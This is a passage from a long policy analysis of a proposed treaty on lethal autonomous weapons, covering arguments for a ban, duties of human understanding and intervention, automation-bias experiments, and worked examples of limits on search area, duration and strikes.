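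Supporters of the ban can reply that, with a missile, someone chose where and when it would strike and must live with that choice. Human Rights Watch quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who argued that a human being has to take the decision to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. In this respect a missile differs substantially from a weapon that roams a district for a week, but only slightly from a drone that searches one trench for ten minutes. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search large areas for a long time, which other parts of the treaty would restrict anyway.

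Opponents can also argue that machines might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can wait until someone shoots at it, since it has no life to protect. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons would not act out of fear or anger, and that soldiers and police officers violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously". If a weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

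Human Rights Watch responds that the dignity concerns would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that some people may die for the sake of a better decision process. That is defensible when the number of deaths is small or uncertain, but very uncomfortable if it is large and well established.

The campaigners' better answer is that accuracy can serve any purpose. Software that can pick out fighters by their appearance can also pick out members of an ethnic group, and a machine will not refuse the order. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse anti-personnel weapons, and that the weapons could spread to criminals and terrorists. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued earlier that even the expected military advantages of fully autonomous weapons could create unjustifiable risks. A government might trust its own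 army with such a weapon and still prefer that nobody had one. A ban would not stop every armed group, but it could make the weapons harder to buy and give governments a reason to prosecute suppliers.

### What better technology would change

Heyns (2017) separated two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". The first is whether machines can follow the law, so the answer may change as they improve. Most arguments for the ban involve both questions.

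| Argument for the ban | Would better technology answer it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody weighs the individual life | No |
| The weapon cannot recognise surrender, wounds or civilian status | Partly, but a drone still could not take prisoners |
| Some groups suffer more errors | Largely, if developers have representative data and test for it |
| Armies could target people by sex, age or ethnicity | No, it would make this easier |
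| Exclusion zones shift the burden to civilians | Partly, since a more discriminating weapon would need fewer of them |
| Fixed labels replace human judgement | No, and greater trust in the machine could make it worse |

The arguments that depend on technology are the most persuasive today, because they concern people whom the law already protects. But they would justify a ban only until someone showed that the weapons could follow the law. A permanent ban has to rest on arguments about dignity, misuse and the erosion of legal judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about those. Moyes defends the ban on moral and precautionary grounds, and does not claim that existing law straightforwardly requires it.

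A precautionary ban also becomes harder to adopt as more armies buy the weapons, because each will have money, training and tactics to lose. The Campaign observed in 2021 that few militaries made extensive use of sensor-based weapons that target people without a human decision, so most would not have to change what they did. States that find the dignity argument unconvincing could still agree to a ban with a review after perhaps ten years, in exchange for evidence from trials. Campaigners would probably resist a review clause, since a ban that might expire creates less stigma, but such a ban would be better than waiting for evidence from a war.

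## Duties to understand, predict and intervene

A munition that attacks only tanks, with a target profile that stays fixed in flight, could escape both bans. Human control over it would then depend on the treaty's positive obligations. The treaty would place these on states, which would each have to divide them among the company that builds the munition, the commander who decides to use it and the operator who activates and watches it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote about what "operators" need, and Article 36 wrote about what "users" need, but neither assigned the duties in detail. The table shows one workable division.

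| Duty | Who would carry it | When it applies | What would show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the weapon | Commander and operator, using the developer's test results | In training and before activation | They can say what else might trigger it |
| Understand the surroundings | Commander | Up to activation, and during the attack where feasible | Recent, dated information about who and what is there |
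| Take time to deliberate | Commander, who sets the workload | Before activation | Records of how long each decision took |
| Predictability | Developer and military testers | Before service and after each change | Trained users correctly forecast what the weapon does in trials |
| Reliability | Developer, testers and maintenance crews | Throughout service | Steady results in realistic conditions |
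| Relay information | Developer | In design and during operation | The operator can check a target against the evidence |
| Allow intervention | Developer, commander and operator | From activation until the weapon stops | Operators stop the weapon in time during exercises |

No treaty yet imposes these duties for autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

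### Understanding the weapon

An operator needs to know what could fool a weapon, but not how to build one. The ICRC compares this to what soldiers need to know about guided bombs. Smoke can block a laser and false signals can mislead a GPS receiver, so a commander has to know which of the two guides the bomb. For an autonomous weapon, the commander also needs to know its target profile, how its sensors perform at night or in bad weather, and how it reacts to tampering or deception.

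The ICRC considers it already unlawful to activate a weapon without knowing what could trigger it besides enemy vehicles. It says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict is "tantamount to blind firing".

Only the developer and the testers can find out most of this, so they have to pass it on in a form that soldiers can use. Human Rights Watch connects this duty with "explainability", a common principle in AI ethics documents. One of these, the Montreal Declaration, says a machine's explanation should take the same form as the justification people would demand from a human making the same kind of decision. Few neural networks could meet that standard. A commander would get more use out of a list of the weapon's known errors, with photographs, such as mistaking grain trailers for armoured vehicles at dusk.

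An army could test whether operators understand a weapon by showing them, for example, fifty pictures, including some of civilian objects, and asking which ones the weapon would attack. It would then compare their answers with the results of the weapon's trials. Operators would need to retake the test after any software update that changed those results.

The duty would fail if the manual described only the intended targets, or if the manufacturer kept its test results secret. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in Geneva in September 2026 that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A commander doesn't need the source code but does need the list of mistakes. A treaty should therefore state that commercial secrecy does not cover test results that users need.

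Many governments already accept a mild version of the duty to understand. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI. It urges them to train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use.

### Understanding the surroundings

A commander who knows that a munition sometimes mistakes combine harvesters for tanks also has to know whether any harvesters are working in the area. Article 36 would require users to "sufficiently evaluate" the context in which a weapon will operate. The ICRC holds that existing law already obliges commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and to keep collecting it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

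To comply, a commander might need aerial pictures from that morning, a report from scouts, and a check on whether aid convoys plan to use the road. The most likely failure is outdated information. For example, the pictures might show empty fields on Tuesday, but if the weather clears overnight, farmers could bring out their harvesters on Wednesday. A commander who launches that day without looking again may destroy a harvester despite understanding the weapon perfectly.

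No proposal specifies how recent the information about an area must be. States could set a maximum age for this information by type of area, perhaps a day for open desert and an hour for a road near a village. Such a rule would be crude, but investigators could check compliance using the dates on the pictures.

### Time to deliberate

In its FAQ, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots describes sufficient time as enough for operators to make the decisions the law requires, such as whether an attack would be proportionate. A fixed number of seconds would not work because a sailor may need only a moment to confirm that an object approaching over open sea is a missile, while an officer may need hours to decide whether to attack a house.

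Commanders control how much officers deliberate mainly by setting their workload. An officer who must judge 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. Faster software will not necessarily allow more time per target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using the American Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, performed comparably to a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. An army could use the time saved to study each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

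Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza may show what happens when people do not deliberate, although Lavender is an AI decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports that officers spent as little as twenty seconds reviewing the output of such systems before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues, however, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

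The two accounts imply different remedies. More time would help an officer who is rushing, but it would do little if a commander had already decided to accept a high rate of mistakes. A duty to record the time spent on each decision and the confidence level in force would let investigators find out whether the problem was rushing or the accepted rate of mistakes.

### Predictability and reliability

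A munition that mistakes every tractor for a tank, but no other civilian vehicle, is reliable because it performs consistently. However, it is not predictable to a commander who does not know about the flaw. Once testers tell the commander about the flaw, the munition becomes predictable, although nobody has changed its software. The commander can then keep it away from farms and use it near a motorway that carries only cars.

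A less reliable munition might mistake one civilian vehicle in twenty for a tank, at random, or about two of every 40 cars it scanned on the motorway. The commander could know the error rate exactly but couldn't tell which cars were in danger. A weapon with a serious but known flaw can therefore be easier to control than one that makes occasional random mistakes.

Predictability depends on what the user knows, so a developer cannot guarantee it alone. Testers could measure it by asking trained users to forecast what the weapon will do in a series of test scenarios, then running the scenarios. If the forecasts are often wrong, either the weapon is erratic or the training is poor, and the army should not use the weapon until it has fixed the problem.

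This kind of test would be hardest to pass with swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another. The ICRC warns that a swarm's behaviour may emerge from how its drones interact, so testers can only estimate how likely a given behaviour is. They may learn little about how fifty drones would behave from a successful trial with five.

Reliability is easier to measure, but a weapon can be unreliable even if one of its components works well. The sensor has to detect the object accurately, the software and fuse have to trigger the strike correctly, and the strike has to hit the object. If each of these steps worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the sequence would work only about 86% of the time.

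Weapons are also less reliable in war than in trials because enemies try to hack and deceive them, so in August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to keep in their draft report a duty to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". An army could claim to comply after testing a new weapon once on a dry range, so it should repeat the trials as the sensors age and the software changes.

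Governments have wavered in their commitment to these qualities. An earlier Geneva draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked only that users be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that drafters had deleted the earlier wording. The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August restored all four qualities, and Human Rights Watch urged governments in September to keep them.

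"Traceable" adds a requirement to keep records, which the other words do not cover. If a munition destroys a tractor, investigators need a record of the sensor data that triggered the strike to tell whether the weapon had a known flaw that the commander ignored or a new one that the testers missed.

### Relaying information and allowing intervention

The developer largely decides what an operator can see. If the screen shows only "tank, 94%", the operator has no basis for disagreeing. A clear picture of the object would let the operator check the identification. The December 2025 draft called on states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures.

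Too much information can be as bad as too little. One person watching video from twelve munitions will probably miss one turning towards a bus. Commanders therefore share this duty, because they decide how many weapons each operator supervises.

The law requires attackers to call off unlawful strikes where feasible. The ICRC therefore concludes that developers should design autonomous weapons that users can monitor and deactivate in time to stop such a strike.

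Compliance would require a working stop button and enough time for the operator to use it. Suppose a munition reports its chosen target ten seconds before impact. If the video takes two seconds to arrive, the operator takes five to recognise a civilian lorry, and the stop command takes one to reach the munition, there are two seconds to spare. If a second munition needs attention at the same moment, the operator may have no time to spare. Only a timed exercise with realistic distractions would show whether operators can intervene in time.

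### Experiments on human supervisors

These duties will protect civilians only if people question a machine when they should. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice "automation bias", and a few experiments have measured it in tasks that resemble targeting.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and did so more often if they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained.

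In five practice rounds with no time limit, these participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell one aircraft from another have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about novices than about trained operators.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

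| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The study's main results, 3.9% and 9.0%, understate the problem because they also count trials in which the AI was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. On that measure, cadets followed the AI about one time in twelve, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%. All these figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

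The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This supports a duty to tell operators how thoroughly a weapon has been tested, at least if the operators have some training.

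Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI can reduce automation bias. The difference between West Point cadets and the public fits that explanation but does not prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, by which time AI was much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

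Supervising a weapon also differs from this task in ways that probably make bias worse. The participants committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas an operator may see the machine's choice first. An operator with a stop button is also most likely to err by failing to act because the machine gives no warning, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure such omissions.

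People can also reject good advice. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew did not believe the system. The researchers found that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

That figure is probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they counted 516 trials for the cadets, and there should have been only about 524 easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

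Civilian research suggests that automation bias depends partly on people's expertise and on how realistic the task is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

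People may also check a machine they trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials and handed the task over completely in only 12.2%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept some control 79.3% of the time. But an operator with seconds to act may not be free to choose verification, as these participants were.

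A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The duty to make weapons reliable therefore conflicts with the duty to supervise them, because an operator who has watched a weapon make 500 correct choices may not look closely at the next one. Armies could insert simulated mistakes into exercises and retrain the operators who miss them.

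The evidence partly supports using supervision by trained people as a safeguard, but not as the only one. Even in favourable conditions, the cadets sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a machine gave a different one.

### The missing minimum score

Governments could object that they cannot comply with a duty if nobody has defined what meets it. The Campaign's "minimum standards" include no figures, Article 36 asks only for "sufficient" understanding, and the Geneva drafts use the word "adequately". An army could therefore choose its own test and declare its weapon adequate.

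Article 36 would settle the rules first and have states share good practice on testing and training afterwards. That makes more sense than setting a single worldwide score, because an error rate that is tolerable on an empty front line can be disastrous in a city. Armies could also improve their scores by choosing easy tests, so 99% from one country might mean less than 95% from another.

A treaty could require each state to set its own pass mark for weapon trials. Before the trials began, the defence ministry would write down where it intended to use the weapon, what error rate it would accept there, and how many tests it needed to be confident of the result. It would do the same for the operators' exam. Weapons reviewers could then check whether the weapon and its users had passed. If the ministry waited for the results before setting the mark, it could choose one low enough for its weapon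 to pass.

A government might still choose a lax standard, but it would have to defend that choice in writing. The objection is therefore a reason to add a procedure for setting standards to the proposals, rather than evidence that the duties are unworkable.

The procedure would also have to be compulsory. In the December 2025 draft, testing and training were among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots argued in response that all provisions to prevent harm should become legal requirements in a binding treaty.

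### Jammed links and engagements that last seconds

The duty to allow intervention faces a more serious practical objection. Armies want autonomy partly because radio links fail and people react slowly, so a weapon that always needed a working link and an attentive operator would lose much of its value.

Speed is the easier problem. A Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if a sailor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the gun has fired 150 rounds. The override is too slow to correct a single burst, but the crew can use it to prevent the next one, and they can turn off automatic mode when an airliner approaches. For such guns, Article 36 relies instead on the crew's understanding and on limits of place and time.

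The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. An army that wants to destroy a parked tank will often have that option, but a ship's crew under missile attack rarely will.

Jamming is harder to deal with because developers have to decide in advance what a munition does when it loses contact. If it stops attacking, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, nobody can call it off when a school bus appears.

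The ICRC says that any weapon its user cannot deactivate must have an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself, and should have a backup that shuts it down once it no longer serves its military purpose. The December 2025 draft was weaker. It called on states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a self-destruct or similar mechanism. A munition with a six-hour timer and no radio link would meet that standard, even though the timer would not stop it if refugees arrived in the second hour. The ICRC warns that such a mechanism alone does not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

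Türkiye stated in September 2026 that the Geneva text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The campaigners have not asked for that. The Campaign's 2019 paper presented intervention as one of several components, and Article 36 did not include intervention among the positive obligations it listed in 2024. But if a treaty did not mention intervention, a manufacturer could leave out a stop function to save money.

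A better rule would require the ability to intervene wherever feasible. Where it is not, the weapon should operate only for as long as the commander's information about the area is likely to stay accurate. For a radar station on a bare hill, that might be several hours. On a road out of a besieged town, where civilians could appear at any moment, the army should not launch the weapon without a working communications link to it.

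## Limits on time, area, targets and number of strikes

A commander's information about a place becomes less accurate with every hour after launch and less complete as the search area grows. The treaty would therefore limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how widely it searches, what it may attack and how many times it may strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed most of these restrictions in 2019 among the "operational components" of control. The restrictions don't require people to understand the weapon's software, and some need only simple technology, such as a timer, which still works when nobody can reach the weapon by radio.

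### What counts as one attack

Most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The Protocol assigns several of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 (2016) concluded that people must make a legal judgement about each attack, so a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new legal judgement by a person.

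Requiring a commander to judge whether each attack is lawful restrains a weapon only if an attack has boundaries. Article 36 accepted that one attack can involve several strikes on several targets, as when a battery shells a column of tanks. But an army might send out weapons to destroy "enemy armour in the province" for a month and call that a single attack. Its commander could then judge the plan lawful on its expected overall results, even if many of the strikes would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the concept of an attack in this way, from tactical decisions about particular places to plans for a whole campaign.

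In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting, Roff and Moyes argued that human control must exist at the tactical level, so a general's order to clear the province of tanks would not be enough. They acknowledged, however, that the law does not specify how close together the targets of one attack must be or how long the attack may last.

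Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, at which point no person is making a decision. SIPRI (2020) says it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected it. The ICRC agrees that an attack begins at activation, but counts each selection and strike as a separate attack. By that count, a munition that destroys five tanks carries out five attacks, all of which began when someone activated it.

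Together, Article 36's rule and the ICRC's way of counting would forbid any weapon from striking twice without a new human decision. That would rule out the Phalanx in automatic mode, an outcome neither organisation wants. The ICRC avoids this by requiring the commander to judge every possible strike in advance, which it accepts is feasible only under strict constraints. Article 36 lets one judgement cover several strikes if they are close enough in place, time and purpose. Both approaches work only with limits on area and duration.

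The boundaries of an attack also affect proportionality. Several governments hold that an army should weigh the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as loitering munitions hitting several radars to disable a single air-defence system, but not for unrelated ones. Under this approach, an army could not use the advantage of destroying a tank in one district to justify civilian deaths in another merely because the same weapon caused both.

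### Two uncertainties and six controls

In its November 2019 policy note, Article 36 based its proposed controls on two uncertainties. The user does not know exactly where and when the weapon will apply force, or what will match the target profile in practice. These uncertainties make each other worse. A profile that sometimes matches tractors is harmless where there are no tractors, but the weapon is more likely to encounter one if it searches a larger area or for longer.

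The note asked governments whether they would accept six controls:

| Subject | What the user would have to do |
|---|---|
| Area | Keep the search area small enough to make the required legal judgements about it |
| Duration | Keep the search short enough for the same purpose |
| Delay | Make sure the search happens soon enough after the legal judgement for that judgement still to be relevant |
| Number of strikes | Set how many times the weapon can apply force in one attack |
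| Mixed surroundings | Keep the weapon away from places where military objects mix with civilian objects that it would also target |
| Type of force | Understand what each strike will do |

"Area" here means the area where the weapon searches for targets, which can be much smaller than its range. Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a leaflet by Article 36, cites the Brimstone anti-tank missile, which an army can release into a "targeting area" to destroy objects with particular signatures. If the missile flies 20 kilometres and searches only the last two, the commander mainly needs to know who is in that stretch.

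The type of force matters because the user doesn't know exactly where the weapon will strike. Article 36 compares a warhead that spreads blast and fragments over a wide area with a single projectile that does little damage around its target. A commander using the warhead has to consider everyone who might be near any possible target.

The control on mixed surroundings is the hardest to interpret. It clearly covers an infrared munition that attacks any warm engine. But a neural network that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank also targets some civilian objects. If the control covered that network, an army could hardly use the network anywhere civilians drive. It would be more workable to apply the control only to kinds of civilian object that testers know will fit the profile, and leave rare mistakes to the limits on area, duration and strikes.

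The Campaign's list also includes the types of target that a weapon may attack. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile of an enemy submarine, but a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The type of target also affects how long a weapon can safely search, because a truck, unlike a tank, can return to civilian use within hours.

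### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the two uncertainties combine. All the figures are invented. A munition searches for tanks in an area where civilians are driving, and the number of civilian vehicles that it should be expected to mistake for tanks is:

*Expected false matches = vehicle density × area × (1 + hourly turnover × hours) × false-match rate*

There are 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Turnover is 50%, so the number of new vehicles arriving each hour is half the number present at the start. The false-match rate is 0.2%, so the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank.

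If the munition searches 10 square kilometres for one hour, it encounters 75 vehicles, 50 that were there at the start and 25 that arrive later. At a false-match rate of 0.2%, the expected number of false matches is 0.15, and the chance of at least one is about 14%. If it searches 400 square kilometres for 24 hours, it encounters 26,000 vehicles, 2,000 at the start and another 1,000 every hour, and the expected number of false matches is 52.

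| Expected false matches | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 400 square kilometres | 6 | 52 |

The munition and its software are the same in all four cases, but the larger area multiplies the risk by 40 and the longer search multiplies it by almost nine. Better recognition would help, but it cannot replace the limits. With software ten times more accurate, the large, long search would still produce about five false matches, roughly 35 times as many as the small, short search with the original software.

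The calculation doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles where civilian ones "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. An attack with 52 expected false matches plainly meets that description. If there is a 14% chance of a single false match, lawyers could disagree, and the law sets no percentage threshold.

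### What a cap on strikes changes

Suppose the 400 square kilometres also contain 20 tanks, and the army sends enough munitions to strike everything that matches. If the munitions recognise every tank, they will find about 72 matches during the day, of which about 52 will be civilian vehicles.

A cap of four strikes would greatly reduce the damage but would not make the attack more accurate. If the matches came in random order, about three of the four strikes would hit civilian vehicles and one would hit a tank. Without the cap, 52 of 72 strikes would hit civilian vehicles, which is about the same proportion.

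In the small area, the cap would hardly matter, because the limits on area and duration would already have removed most of the risk to civilian vehicles. If scouts had seen four tanks there, the munitions would find about 4.15 matches, and only about one strike in 28 would hit a civilian vehicle. The cap would still limit the harm if the assumptions were wrong. For example, if a software fault made the weapon match every lorry on a road, a cap of four would stop it after the fourth strike.

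A limit on the number of strikes has to apply to the whole attack, not to each weapon. Most loitering munitions can strike only once, so an army could launch 70 of them without breaking a limit of one strike per weapon.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the density of civilian traffic is known. A commander can base the figure for the next hour on recent pictures, but the figure for the next 24 hours is a forecast, which an evacuation could make wrong by a factor of ten. The formula therefore understates the case for short searches, because it counts the extra vehicles in a longer search but not the commander's greater uncertainty about how many there will be.

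It also assumes that vehicles are spread evenly and that mistakes are independent. But vehicles gather on roads and at markets, and a weapon that mistakes one grain trailer for a tank may well do the same with the next ten. The true figure could be far above the average in harvest week and far below it in winter. A munition that circles for hours may also view a parked tractor from many angles, and each view is another chance to misidentify it.

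The formula counts every false match as one, whether it is a parked van or a bus with 40 passengers. It does not count people near a correctly identified tank, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

Finally, Article 36 pointed out in 2016 that a long operation can go wrong even if nobody enters the area, because the commander may no longer want the attack. If a local ceasefire has begun, a munition that correctly identifies and strikes a tank carries out an attack that its own side wanted to prevent.

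### A standard or fixed numbers

The proposals set no maximum area or duration. The policy note calls for both to be controlled "such that human users can fulfil their legal obligations". The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS likewise mentions types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements but gives no figures.

The drafters had good reasons not to set numerical limits. Article 36 thought that such limits on strikes and explosive force were "perhaps inevitably arbitrary", given the range of weapons a treaty would cover. Roff and Moyes had already written that "timely" human action might mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting.

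A single limit for all weapons could be too loose in some places and too strict in others. Suppose a treaty allowed every weapon to search 10 square kilometres for one hour. In a city with 500 vehicles per square kilometre, a munition that mistook 0.3% of vehicles for targets would be expected to make 15 false matches while staying within the limit. Over an empty desert, the limit would forbid longer searches that endangered nobody. Armies might also assume that any search within the limit was acceptable, or launch a new munition every hour without checking the area again.

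Numerical limits have the advantage that people can check them. An engineer can build a one-hour timer into a weapon, and an investigator can later read the log to see whether the limit was kept. States have agreed on numerical limits before, such as when they exempted some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from the ban on cluster munitions.

An open standard is much harder to enforce because the commander who wants to use the weapon also decides what the standard requires, and an overconfident commander will set generous limits in good faith. Governments can also easily argue that an open standard changes nothing, especially if it only requires users to meet their existing obligations. Türkiye told the Geneva expert group that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript.

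Some of the proposed wording is also weak because it depends on what counts as an "attack". In August 2019, Article 36 proposed limits that would let a commander fulfil their legal obligations "in relation to an attack", but the group's main worry was that armies would stretch the meaning of that word. If an army could treat a month of strikes as one attack, it could also argue that a month was an acceptable duration. Article 36's 2024 wording avoids part of this problem by limiting the duration and area of "system functioning". A treaty could go further and apply the limits to each activation, which investigators can date.

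A treaty could also combine the two approaches by keeping the general standard but requiring the commander to enter four figures before activating a weapon: the search area, the latest time at which the search may begin, its maximum duration and the maximum number of strikes. The weapon would enforce these limits, and the army would record them and the reasons for them. Article 36 already wants users to set the number of strikes, and this would extend the idea to the other limits. A commander could still enter 400 square kilometres and 24 hours, but would have to explain how anyone could know what the munition would encounter there.

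### An empty stretch of sea

Suppose a navy wants to search 2,000 square kilometres of sea for one class of enemy warship, and its radar shows no civilian vessels there. A fixed limit of 10 square kilometres on the search area would serve no purpose. Article 36 recognised in 2016 that people may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

The formula wrongly gives zero false matches for a search of any length, because it estimates new arrivals from the traffic already present, and a ship can come from outside the area. If the navy has also checked a belt 50 kilometres wide around the edge, a merchant ship travelling at 20 knots (37 kilometres an hour) would take about 80 minutes to cross the belt, so the commander can rely on the radar picture for about that long. Continuous surveillance would allow a longer search if someone could stop the weapon when a ship approached.

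The answer depends on the type of target. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cross the same belt in just over three minutes. A search that was safe with a weapon that attacks only warships could be reckless if the weapon also attacks aircraft.

Even an area with no civilian traffic may contain ships that are unlawful to attack, such as a damaged warship that is trying to surrender. The limits reduce the chance of hitting a merchant ship, but someone still has to watch for changes like this where that is feasible.

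### A swarm of fifty drones

Limits on time, area and number of strikes have to apply to a swarm as a whole, because strict limits on each drone can still leave the attack very loosely limited. Suppose an army sends 50 small drones to look for tanks, and limits each drone to 10 square kilometres, one hour and one strike. If the drones search separate areas, the swarm covers 500 square kilometres and can strike 50 times.

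Keeping all the drones inside the same 10 square kilometres would help less than it might seem. If every drone examined all 75 civilian vehicles in the worked example and made mistakes independently, the swarm would wrongly match an average of about seven vehicles instead of 0.15. If all the drones made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 0.15. The figure for real drones would probably fall between the two, because they would share software but see each vehicle from different angles.

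The army could reduce the risk by letting the swarm strike only when two drones agree. This would work well if the drones' mistakes were independent, but would hardly help if both had learned to confuse the same trailer with a tank. Testers would have to find out whether the drones tend to make the same mistakes before a commander could choose a sensible area.

A swarm also makes it harder to say what one attack is. Roff and Moyes warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons could strike widely scattered objects of the same type, which would leave the commander with less information about each place. Fifty drones that attack one tank company in a wood share an objective, and one commander can study the wood. If they spread out over a region to attack any tank they find, the strikes have only the launch in common. The army should then divide the swarm into groups and make a separate judgement for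 each group's area.

### A long-range drone that loses its link

Suppose a drone has to fly 1,000 kilometres to search 10 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers. It travels at 150 kilometres an hour and will search for ten minutes. The area is small and the search is short, but the drone arrives six hours and 40 minutes after launch. If it takes off at three in the morning, when the roads are empty, it will begin its search at 9.40, in the middle of the day's traffic.

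The limit on delay therefore has to be separate from the limit on duration. In a March 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, the Red Cross likewise said that planning assumptions "must have continuing validity until the execution of the attack". With a working link, the commander can look at new pictures at 9.30 and decide again. The drone's long flight then matters little, because the commander's last judgement is only ten minutes old.

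If jamming cuts the link on the way, the commander cannot make that second decision. The army might argue that the launch order authorised the whole mission, and Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript mentions functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The limit on delay would make that authorisation expire after a set time, and the drone should then abandon the search unless someone has renewed the order. A delay of nearly seven hours would be too long for launchers that use public roads.

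Jamming may defeat the limit on area as well. If the drone also loses satellite navigation for the last 500 kilometres, and its backup system drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it will arrive 5 kilometres off course. A square of 10 square kilometres is about 3.2 kilometres across, so the drone would search entirely outside it while its software registered that it was inside. The limit on area therefore needs a second rule that the weapon must not start searching unless it can establish its position accurately enough to stay inside the area the commander has checked.

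## Legal precedents, enforcement and the claim that existing law is enough

Some governments have suggested that a treaty would be hard to write because autonomous weapons are so new. In October 2020 Human Rights Watch replied with *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, a study that finds an earlier treaty or principle for each part of the Campaign's proposal. Docherty, again the lead writer, accepted that no single source was a complete model, and some of the precedents fit much better than others.

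| Element of the proposal | Main precedents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| General obligation | Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, on distinction; Article 1 of the Arms Trade Treaty | Close for Article 48, loose for the Arms Trade Treaty |
| Bans on development, production and use | Treaties on chemical weapons, mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons | Close |
| Ban on a new technology that has civilian uses | The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers | Loose |
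| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Treaties on mines, biological weapons and chemical weapons | Close in reasoning, loose in drafting |
| Ban on systems that target people | Human rights treaties and declarations | Loose |
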